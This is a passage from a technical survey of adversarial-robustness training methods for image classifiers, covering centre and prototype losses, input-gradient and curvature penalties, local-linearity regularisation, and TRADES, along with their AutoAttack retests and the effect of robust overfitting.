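They also wrote that the original paper had no analysis of adaptive attacks, which is not quite right. Pang and colleagues describe attacks adapted to the centre loss and say they used them for all the results above. Their untargeted PGD maximised the distance from the correct centre, which amounts to maximising the training loss. This makes a poor attack, because a higher loss doesn't always bring the features closer to being misclassified. In the three-class example, features at (30, 0) are 20 away from the cat's centre and have a loss of 200, but the cat is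 still the nearest class. Features just past the midpoint between cat and dog have a loss of only about 37.5, and the network classifies them as dog. An attacker who follows the training loss may prefer the first point. The gradient also gives little help at the start. It is zero for features exactly on the centre, and the attack pushes features very close to the centre further in whatever direction they already lie.

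Their targeted PGD minimised the distance to a wrong centre, essentially as the attack by Tramèr and colleagues did, but left 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. The latter attack lowered accuracy further, probably because it tried every wrong centre in turn, while the original seems to have used one target per picture.

Tramèr and colleagues drew the general rule that whenever a defence changes the training loss, the evaluator should study the attack loss carefully. The failure of the untargeted attack shows that copying the new training loss into the attack is not enough. The evaluator needs a quantity that guarantees a wrong answer once it is low or high enough. Distance to a wrong centre, such as the dog's, is one such quantity, because features whose distance from the dog's centre is less than half the spacing between centres are closer to it than to any other.

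They found a similar weakness in a defence by Verma and Swami, which spreads binary codewords over several networks. Its reported accuracy was still nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every picture the same uniform grey. Removing some unstable steps from the calculation and attacking the logits cut accuracy at the usual limit from 57% to under 5%. Tailored attacks are still needed. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), for example, targets defences that add "dummy" classes to the network.

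### Prototype conformity loss

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, let the network learn its centres, which they called prototypes. Their loss, added to cross-entropy, is

L = ‖f − w_y‖ − [1/(K − 1)] Σ (‖f − w_j‖ + ‖w_y − w_j‖)  (sum over the wrong classes)

where f is the feature vector and w_j the prototype of class j. The first term pulls a picture towards its own prototype. The terms in the sum push it away from the others and push the prototypes apart.

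Mustafa and colleagues stated the condition missing from Pang's theory. No attack can succeed if permitted changes can move a picture's features only a limited distance, and the features of pictures from different classes are always more than twice that distance apart. But their loss measures only the separation, and the loss has no lower limit. Doubling every feature and prototype doubles the separation and lowers the loss, but it also doubles the distance an attacker can move the features, so it gives no extra protection. Pang and colleagues criticised cross-entropy for the same weakness.

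The method applies the loss at three depths of a 110-layer network. To do this, it adds a small branch of extra layers during training that converts intermediate features into a shorter vector. At test time the network makes an ordinary softmax prediction without these layers, so the method still counts as a loss-only defence, although it changes more than the loss formula during training. Training also takes longer, with 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set using cross-entropy alone and then 300 more.

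Clean accuracy was 90.45%, against 90.80% for cross-entropy, and accuracy under PGD rose from 0.01% to 27.2%. Using the loss only at the last of the three depths gave 13.56%, and combining the method with adversarial training gave 46.7%. The attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit, so a pixel that started at one edge of the permitted range could move no further than the middle. Mustafa and colleagues also attacked the combined training loss, with access to the prototypes, and accuracy was almost the same, at 27.09%. As with the centre loss, attacking the training loss did not remove the need to test attacks aimed directly at the classifier's decision.

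They also ran the three checks for masking that Li and colleagues later used on the probabilistically compact loss, and the defence passed all of them.

### Under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tested both methods at a limit of 8/255. Their appendix and reference list confirm that the two centre-loss networks come from Pang's paper. One was trained without adversarial examples and the other with them. The reported figures match the paper's results for the 110-layer network and for a 32-layer network with untargeted adversarial training.

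| Attack | Centre loss | Centre loss with adversarial training | Prototype conformity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.52% | 80.89% | 89.16% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 89.48% | 57.07% | 8.16% |
| PGD on DLR, targeted | 0.00% | 43.50% | 1.13% |
| FAB, targeted | 0.00% | 44.06% | 0.71% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 49.73% | 33.91% |
| All four | 0.00% | 43.48% | 0.28% |
| Originally reported | 31.4% | 55.0% | 32.32% |

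The choice of attack loss accounts for almost all of the centre loss's apparent robustness. With the same automatic step rule, PGD left 89.48% accuracy when it used cross-entropy and 0% when it used the targeted DLR loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits. Breaking the defence did not require an attack designed specifically for it. Random search, which exposed several of the earlier defences, was much less effective here.

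The 32.32% listed for the prototype conformity loss is hard to trace. Mustafa and colleagues report 27.2% without adversarial training in their paper and 31.10% on their code page. Which figure is right makes little difference, since only 0.28% is left.

The adversarially trained network kept 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it has real robustness, but the centre loss may have contributed none of it. In Pang's own test, the centre loss scored only 1.1 points higher than cross-entropy with the same adversarial training. AutoAttack lowered the network's reported accuracy by 11.5 points, compared with 3 to 5 points for several networks trained adversarially with cross-entropy, including Mądry's. Croce and Hein did not test the matching cross-entropy network, so the centre loss may even have reduced robustness.

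Pang and colleagues had expected the two methods to work well together. If training uses both a picture and its adversarial version, pulling both towards the same centre also limits the distance between them, much as adversarial logit pairing does. But logit pairing added little against strong enough attacks.

### Clustering adversarial examples

Losses that cluster features have held up better when adversarial training was part of the method from the start. Mao and colleagues trained a network with metric learning, a family of losses on the distances between examples. It reached 47.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for Mądry's network, which has the same architecture. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 86.21% compared with 87.14%. The loss acts on the features of altered pictures as well as clean ones, so training at least measures how far an attack can move those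 features.

Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, combine several of these ideas. Their clean-picture loss is cross-entropy plus a weighted squared distance to the correct class's prototype:

L = CE + (λ/2)‖f − c_y‖²

The prototypes c_j also serve as the weights of the last layer, and they all have the same length, which rules out the unlimited growth that Mustafa's loss allows. A further term pushes each prototype away from the nearest other one, and another keeps the probabilities for a clean picture and its adversarial version similar. Only clean pictures update the prototypes, so attacks cannot shift them during training. Both clean and adversarial pictures train the layers that produce the features. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues report higher clean accuracy than other adversarial training methods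 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They call the robustness competitive in the abstract, but say in the introduction that it consistently exceeds that of the best existing methods.

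## Penalising the loss's sensitivity to the input

The clean-image losses described so far do not directly limit how much the output changes when the pixels change. A gradient penalty is meant to limit this change by adding to cross-entropy a term that measures how steeply the loss changes with the input. Networks trained with such penalties have kept most of their reported robustness under AutoAttack, though the simpler versions are less robust than adversarially trained networks.

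### From the worst case to a penalty

Close to a picture x, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the pixel values. If pixel value i changes by δ_i, and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to that value, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ δ_i g_i

An attacker who may move each value by at most ε does best to move it by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of g_i, as in the fast gradient sign method. Each value then adds ε|g_i| to the loss, which gives

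worst loss ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

where ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradients. If that sum is 20 and the limit is 8/255, the attack adds 20 × 8/255, or about 0.63. A cat picture with a clean loss of 0.41 would then have a loss of about 1.04, so the cat's probability would fall from 0.665 to about 0.36.

Minimising the right-hand side approximates adversarial training without generating any adversarial examples. Many papers square the gradient instead. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derived the square by replacing the fixed limit on the size of the change with a penalty that grows with that size. If the attacker's penalty for a change of size v is v²/(2c), the attacker's largest possible net gain from a slope g is cg²/2.

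### Differentiating twice

Ordinary training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. Here the loss already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, so the program has to differentiate that derivative with respect to the weights. For a model with one weight w, one input x and the loss (wx)², the derivative with respect to x is 2w²x, and differentiating that with respect to w gives 4wx. In a deep network, the second differentiation runs back through all the calculations of the first, which takes time and memory.

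In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that this penalty made each batch take slightly more than twice as long. With adversarial training on a mixture of clean and one-step examples, each batch took closer to three times as long. The table adds later measurements, including those in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024).

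| Measurement | Standard | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and Oberman, CIFAR-10, whole run | 2.06 hours | 5.15 hours | 12.10 hours (7 steps) |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, ImageNet, one batch | 0.749 seconds | 1.848 seconds | 2.943 seconds (3 steps) |

In both cases the penalty multiplied training time by about 2.5, so its speed advantage over adversarial training depends on how many attack steps adversarial training uses.

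Finlay and Oberman avoided the second differentiation with a finite difference, which compares the loss at two nearby points:

‖∇ₓL‖² ≈ {[L(x + hd) − L(x)] / h}²

Here d is a unit-length step in the direction of the gradient, and h is a small number. The program finds d with one ordinary pass, treats it as fixed, and then differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights. On CIFAR-10 networks, this method was about 50% faster than differentiating twice. On ImageNet, using four GPUs, the penalty raised training time from 20.3 to 33.9 hours.

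### From double backpropagation to a defence

The penalty is older than the study of adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun introduced it in 1992 as double backpropagation, to make networks more accurate on new data. According to *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), Ororbia and colleagues rediscovered the formula, named it DataGrad and intended it as a defence against adversarial examples. They implemented only an approximation, which penalised the difference in loss between each picture and an adversarial version of it.

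Ross and Doshi-Velez then tested exact double backpropagation on handwritten digits, house numbers and printed letters. Their networks did well on one-step adversarial examples generated using other networks, but looked vulnerable to examples generated using the defended networks themselves. They concluded that the penalty gave at least as much robustness as adversarial training. That comparison is weak because both the adversarial training and most of the accuracy tests used single-step attacks.

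In a more unusual test, they showed adversarial digits to eleven people. The participants judged the attacker's chosen digit to be the most plausible label for 2.0% of the pictures when the attack had targeted an ordinary network, and for 16.4% when it had targeted the network with the gradient penalty. Some of these attacks had therefore produced something close to a different digit, but they still count as ordinary failures when robust accuracy is calculated.

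Finlay and Oberman ran a harder test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using the best of four attacks for each picture, including one that uses no gradients. At a limit of 8/255, accuracy was 41.3% with the penalty, 54.0% with seven-step adversarial training and 1.1% with neither. They report that adversarial training was about 5 points better than the penalty, but the difference between these figures is 12.7 points. The penalty reduced clean accuracy from 95.6% to 91.0%, while adversarial training reduced it to 83.7%.

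### What the slope at one picture leaves out

*L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) quotes an earlier warning that double backpropagation constrains the network only very near the training examples. Finlay and Oberman added the missing term to the estimate:

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ + ω(ε)

where ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed the straight-line prediction. The gradient penalty lowers the middle term, but ω can remain large.

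Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how much this matters when the loss bends upwards like a parabola. Let c be the rise in loss that produces a mistake, g the gradient and ν the largest curvature, which measures how fast the slope itself changes. The distance r to the nearest adversarial example is then at least

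r ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · [√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1]

In one dimension, the two sides are equal for an attack in the direction that raises the loss. The table gives four cases with c = 1.

| Slope at the picture | Curvature | Distance predicted from slope alone | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 10 | 5.0 |

Between the second and third rows, the slope falls tenfold and the straight-line prediction rises from 1 to 10, but the true distance rises only from 0.50 to 0.68. Reducing the curvature as well raises the true distance to 5.0.

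### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that adversarial training reduces this curvature even without an explicit penalty. They trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network further on adversarial examples. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the ordinary network's accuracy was 38.0% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss surface has little curvature, a one-step attack is almost as effective as a 20-step one.

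Adversarial training makes the loss surface both straighter and flatter. The straightening seems to conflict with the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, but a straight surface is dangerous only if it is also steep.

To test whether low curvature causes the robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, in a method they called CURE:

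L = CE(x) + γ‖∇ₓCE(x + hz) − ∇ₓCE(x)‖²

The second term, weighted by γ, compares the gradient at the picture with the gradient a short distance h away in direction z. A full measurement of curvature would cover all 3,072 pixel directions, but only a few of them have much curvature. The gradient lines up well with the most curved direction, so z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to unit length. The distance h is finite, which matters because common networks consist of many linear pieces joined at kinks. The logits have no curvature within a piece, so detecting the bend requires comparing gradients some distance apart.

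CURE compares the loss gradient at the original input with the gradient at one preset point in the direction a one-step attack would take, without searching for a bad input. Wong and colleagues found that training on the loss at such a point, as one-step adversarial training does, can fail completely. Penalising the change in gradient worked much better. The penalty takes two backward passes, against about ten for a strong attack, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it for only 20 passes through the data, starting from an ordinary trained network.

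The larger of their two networks correctly classified 83.1% of clean pictures and 41.4% of pictures attacked with 20-step PGD, both about four points below Mądry's network. Its accuracy fell only to 41.1% with 100 PGD steps, and was 44.5% under SPSA.

### Penalising local non-linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, went after the error term itself. For any permitted change δ, they measured how far the true loss lies from the straight-line prediction:

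e(δ) = |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x)|

Suppose the clean loss is 0.41 and the straight line predicts 1.04 at some altered picture, but the true loss there is 2.50. The error is 1.46. Training searches for the change δ* with the largest error, using a few steps of PGD on e instead of on the loss, and then minimises

L(x) + λ · e(δ*) + μ · |δ*·∇ₓL(x)|

with λ and μ as weights. The last two terms correspond to the two ways in which an attack can raise the loss, through a steep slope and through a departure from the slope. Unlike CURE, then, this method does search for a bad input during training, though "bad" here means badly predicted.

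Qin and colleagues also argued that the error term can be enough by itself. The basic reason is that cross-entropy cannot fall below zero. If a picture's loss is already close to zero, a steep straight line from that point would soon run below zero in the downhill direction. A loss surface that is nearly straight around the picture must therefore also be nearly level. They proved a more detailed bound under some approximations. In practice, keeping the slope term still helped, especially on ImageNet.

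The linearity penalty needs fewer search steps than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with one or two steps had 0.0% accuracy under Qin's strongest attack, and it needed four steps to reach 45.91%. The linearity penalty reached 44.50% with two. With only one or two steps, adversarial training can lower its loss by curving the loss surface so that the search fails to find strong adversarial examples. The linearity penalty prevents this by penalising the curvature.

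On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, Qin and colleagues compared two-step training on their loss with 30-step adversarial training. Their network scored 72.7% on clean pictures and 47.0% under attack, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processor cores. But at 16/255, both methods left about 6% accuracy under attack, and clean accuracy was 51.2% with the linearity penalty, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training.

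### What AutoAttack left

Croce and Hein tested both methods on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. The table compares the results with those for the centre loss and for Mądry's adversarially trained network.

| Training | Clean | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre loss | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Curvature penalty, smaller network | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| Curvature penalty, larger network | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
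| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Local-linearity penalty | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |

Accuracy with the curvature penalty fell by less than three points in each case, about as much as that of Mądry's network. The local-linearity network was the only one in Croce and Hein's tests whose published accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. Qin and colleagues had already attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

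Both penalties make the loss's local slope a better guide to its value further from the input, which makes gradient masking less likely. This is a good reason for their figures to hold up when those of the centre loss fell to zero.

The penalty accounts for only part of the 14-point gap between the curvature and linearity results. Qin and colleagues retrained CURE with a smooth activation function and a different learning-rate schedule, and its accuracy under their strongest attack rose from 37.57% to 45.43%. When all three methods used the same architecture, the linearity penalty reached 52.81%, adversarial training 49.79% and retrained CURE 45.51%, so the linearity penalty led adversarial training by about three points.

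### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

By 2019 the plain gradient penalty looked like the weakest of the three methods. Finlay and Oberman's best ImageNet network, at a limit of 2/255, still had the right answer among its five top guesses for only 47% of pictures under attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to it five years later with a Swin Transformer, a modern architecture that processes a picture as a grid of patches. They trained it on

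L = 0.8 · CE + 1.2 · (ε/σ)‖∇ₓCE‖₁

which is the first-order estimate with adjusted weights. (The constant σ, 0.225, allows for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network.) Training started from a network already trained on clean pictures and used no altered ones. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
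| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, 3 steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the training time. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for the penalty, but several checks suggest that the robustness is not due to gradient masking. Doubling the steps of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. Adversarial examples built on the adversarially trained network were much less effective against the penalised network than examples built on the penalised network itself.

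On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the penalty gave 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, while three-step adversarial training gave 69.81% and 42.05%. The penalty compares well here against a weak baseline. Croce and Hein measured 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% under AutoAttack for the network by Wong and colleagues, whose one-step training takes less compute than the penalty.

The better argument for the penalty over one-step training is that training with it is stable. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the Swin Transformer on one-step examples with random starts, it came within 0.8 points of the penalised network and then collapsed. Some epochs later, it had 52% accuracy under the one-step attack it had trained on, but 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD. The penalised network never collapsed.

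### Why the activation function matters

An activation function is the non-linear function that a network applies between its layers. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Transformers mostly use smooth functions such as GELU, whose slope changes gradually.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that this was why the penalty had done so badly before. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELU or the similar SiLU, and trained each version on ImageNet with the same settings.

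| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations added more than 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty, but less than two with adversarial training. The second differentiation probably explains this difference. It measures how the slopes change when the weights move slightly, but the slope of a ReLU stays constant until the neuron switches on or off, when it jumps. The calculation leaves out these jumps, so following it may not lower the penalty. The clean accuracy of 16.94% also suggests that training itself broke down, since a trade-off would have improved robustness somewhat.

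Some gradient penalties work with ReLU. Finlay and Oberman's 41.3% on CIFAR-10 came from ReLU networks. They used a finite difference, which compares two points and so picks up some of the kinks between them, and they argued that this also restrains ω. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even on smooth networks, accuracy crashed if the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes or the initial learning rate was too high.

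Given this finding, developers can apply the method by changing only the loss if their network already has smooth activations. With a ReLU network, they have to change the architecture first or use a finite difference.

### Away from the clean picture

The remaining gap to adversarial training fits the curvature argument. At the clean pictures, the two Swin Transformers had the same average gradient length, 0.31, and almost the same curvature relative to gradient length. But the gradient and the curvature both grew faster in the penalised network along the line from each clean picture to its attacked version. Applying the penalty at adversarial pictures closed the gap, with 56.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, but finding those pictures requires the search that the penalty was meant to avoid.

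The direction of the gradient seems to matter as well as its size. In robust networks, the gradients concentrate on the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its gradients with image edges, without penalising the size of the gradients, and it kept 35.02% accuracy under attacks of size 4/255.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids using the derivative with respect to the input. At each training step, the method computes a few directions to which the network is most sensitive and penalises its response along them. For inputs with 784 values, removing seven of these directions from adversarial perturbations reduced their effect by about two thirds, while removing seven random directions reduced it by almost nothing. Training took as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps, less than three-step adversarial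 training. The argument for the method assumes small perturbations, and multi-step adversarial training still performed much better when the perturbation limit was large.

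## TRADES: separating accuracy from stability in adversarial training

Gradient penalties are meant to keep a network's loss stable around each image without searching for adversarial examples. TRADES, a loss published in 2019, does search for them and has separate terms for accuracy and stability. It is one of the standard baselines for new work on adversarial training.

### The min-max objective

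TRADES modifies the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change to a picture can cause, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. This form comes from robust optimisation, a field that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. It is attractive because an inner maximum close to zero for a picture guarantees that no permitted change to that picture can fool the network.

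PGD only approximates the maximum, so the guarantee depends on how close it gets. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers.

The objective depends only on the network's output for the altered picture. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 on the altered picture, the loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, whether the probability on the clean picture was 0.9 or 0.6. The objective also has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up in return for robustness.

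### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started by splitting the robust error, the share of pictures that an attacker can get misclassified. Some of these pictures the network gets wrong without any attack, and their share is the natural error. The network classifies the others correctly until somebody alters them, which means that they lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their share is the boundary error. No picture belongs to both groups, so

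robust error = natural error + boundary error

The boundary error is therefore clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its natural error is 12.86% and its boundary error is at least 43.10%. Most of its errors under attack are on images it classifies correctly when they are unperturbed.

Lowering either natural or robust error can raise the other. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a stripe with the opposite label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its output, so its robust error is also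 50%, the lowest possible here.

### From the split to a loss

Both errors count pictures, and each picture's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as it crosses a boundary, so neither error provides a useful gradient. Training needs smooth substitutes that are never smaller than the counts. An ordinary classification loss replaces the natural error.

The boundary error takes two steps. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives a single score f, whose sign is its prediction. Zhang and colleagues first drop the requirement that the clean prediction be correct, which can only enlarge the group of pictures. What remains is the share of pictures for which some permitted x′ gets a score of the opposite sign, so that the product f(x)·f(x′) is negative. They then replace this count with a smooth function of the product, such as

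φ(a) = log₂(1 + exp(−a))

With a clean score of 3 and an adversarial score of −1, the product is −3 and φ is 4.40, above the count of 1. With scores of 3 and 1, φ is 0.07, above the count of 0. This term compares the network's two answers only with each other, so the correct label no longer appears in it.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that no better bound of this kind holds for all data, because theirs is nearly exact for some distributions, but this doesn't show that it is tight for photographs. They tested it on handwritten 1s and 3s and described the gap between the two sides of the bound, 0.006 to 0.007, as very small. But the robust error in that test was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it was meant to estimate.

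The proofs cover two classes. For more than two, Zhang and colleagues put cross-entropy in place of φ, a step they describe as heuristic. Later papers, among them Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024), in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, write the loss with a KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

L = CE(x, y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)), where KL = Σ p_i log(p_i / p′_i)

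Here p_i are the probabilities for the clean picture, p′_i those for the altered one, and β is the weight of the second term. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ. The cross-entropy between the two outputs exceeds the KL divergence by an amount that depends only on the clean output, so both forms lead to the same attack.)

Take a clean output of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), an adversarial output of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a weight of 6. The cross-entropy on the clean picture is −log 0.9 = 0.105. The KL term is

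0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.3) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.1) = 0.365 − 0.090 − 0.035 = 0.24

and the total loss is 0.105 + 6 × 0.24, or about 1.55. Nearly all of it comes from the change in the output, although the network classifies both versions correctly.

Because the KL term does not require the clean prediction to be correct, training can pull a right prediction and a wrong one towards each other. Suppose the network misclassifies a clean picture of a cat with probabilities (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), where the first is for cat, and an alteration changes them to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which gives the right answer. The KL term is then about 0.4, even though the alteration corrected the mistake. Some later losses treat misclassified pictures differently for this reason.

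### What the inner attack maximises

For each batch, the training program computes the clean outputs and holds them fixed while it searches for x′. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each picture, then takes ten steps of PGD to increase the KL divergence between the clean and altered outputs, instead of the cross-entropy. Without the noise, the attack would never move, because the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean picture and its gradient there is also zero. After the search, one weight update lowers the whole loss, and both outputs can change.

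The attack in TRADES searches for the x′ that changes the network's output the most, whereas Mądry's searches for the x′ with the highest loss on the true label. Adversarial logit pairing also penalizes differences between the outputs for x and x′, but it generates x′ by maximizing that loss and compares the outputs only afterwards.

TRADES needs about as much computation as adversarial logit pairing, since its weight update also uses both the clean picture and the altered one.

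### Raising the weight

Setting β to 0 leaves only the clean loss, while a very large β makes the total loss lowest when the network gives every picture the same output, like the classifier that always answers "positive". Zhang and colleagues tested values between these extremes on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 (a fairly small standard network) and a 20-step PGD attack.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
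|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each point of robustness gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of accuracy under attack and loses 4.3 points of clean accuracy. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6.0 points and loses 5.3, and the last step, from 4 to 5, adds 0.4 and loses 1.2. If every mistake matters equally, going from 1 to 5 reduces total mistakes only when attackers have altered more than about 47% of the inputs. A developer who expects far fewer attacks but still chooses a high β must therefore think that mistakes under attack are much more harmful than ordinary ones.

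On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point over a similar range of weights, while robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.1 rose from 91.09% to 95.65%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small drop to the task being easier.

### The results and their retest

Zhang and colleagues got their main CIFAR-10 result with β = 6 and a larger model, a wide residual network with 34 layers and a width factor of 10. It scored 84.92% on clean images and 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD, while Mądry's network scored 47.04% under the same attack. With 1,000 steps, the TRADES network still scored 56.43%. The method also won the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers needed perturbations 11.41% larger on average to fool the winning entry than the runner-up.

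Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on this network, Mądry's network, and a third from Rice, Wong and Kolter's *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Rice, Wong and Kolter trained theirs with Mądry's objective but stopped early.

| Training | Layers, width | ε | Clean | AutoAttack | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, original | 34, 10 | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10% |
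| TRADES, β = 6 | 34, 10 | 0.031 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 31.84% |
| Adversarial, stopped early | 34, 20 | 8/255 | 85.34% | 53.42% | 31.92% |

AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of TRADES by 3.4 points, about as much as it lowered Mądry's, so the robustness is real. TRADES has 2.2 points more natural error than Mądry's network but 11.3 points less boundary error, which is the tradeoff the loss was designed to make.

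However, the third network shows nearly the same trade-off without the KL term. The comparison is not quite even, because Croce and Hein tested TRADES at a limit of 0.031 (7.9/255), about 1% smaller than the limit for the other networks. More importantly, the network by Rice and colleagues is twice as wide, so it has roughly four times as many weights.

### Early stopping as a rival explanation

Stopping early helps because it avoids robust overfitting, the fall in accuracy under attack as training continues. When Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the adversarial loss on the training images was still decreasing. The same decline appeared on house numbers, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, further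 training of a released network cut accuracy under attacks of size 4/255 from 37.3% to 14.5%.

TRADES overfits as well. When Rice and colleagues ran the released code to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. The published TRADES result came from an early checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the decline. For a fair comparison, Mądry's objective should also be tested at an early checkpoint. Tested this way, a network with 28 layers and width 10 reached 57.7% under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, compared with 56.6% for TRADES. Under a slightly stronger version of PGD, the figures were 56.8% and 55.0%. Rice and colleagues called the two architectures the same, but Zhang and colleagues report 34 layers, so Mądry's objective achieved higher robust accuracy with a shallower network.

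Choosing the checkpoint by its score on the test pictures leaks information about the test into training, but the effect was small. When Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint for a smaller network using 1,000 held-out training pictures instead, robust accuracy was 53.1% rather than 53.3%. They also tried heavier penalties on the weights, masking patches of the pictures, and blending pairs of pictures. None of these did better than stopping early, and only extra unlabelled pictures clearly improved results when combined with it.

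From this they concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the recent improvements on adversarial training. However, PGD on cross-entropy overstates the robustness of plain adversarial training, perhaps because the network has trained against exactly that attack. In Croce and Hein's tests, the early-stopped network had 57.00% accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD on cross-entropy, and TRADES had 55.28%. Under the full set of attacks, the early-stopped network's lead fell from 1.7 points to 0.3.

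A fairer test trains the same network with each loss on the same schedule, then evaluates both models with AutoAttack. Al-Najjar and colleagues did this with ResNet-18 at a perturbation size of 8/255, using early stopping for both losses and averaging the results over three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 84.96% | 47.17% | 56.41% | 22.49% |
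| TRADES, β = 5 | 84.09% | 50.26% | 57.23% | 23.83% |

With early stopping, TRADES leads by 3.1 points in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy is 0.9 points lower. On CIFAR-100 it does better on both measures. Without early stopping, its robust accuracy lead on CIFAR-10 is 3.7 points, so robust overfitting explains little of the lead in this set-up.

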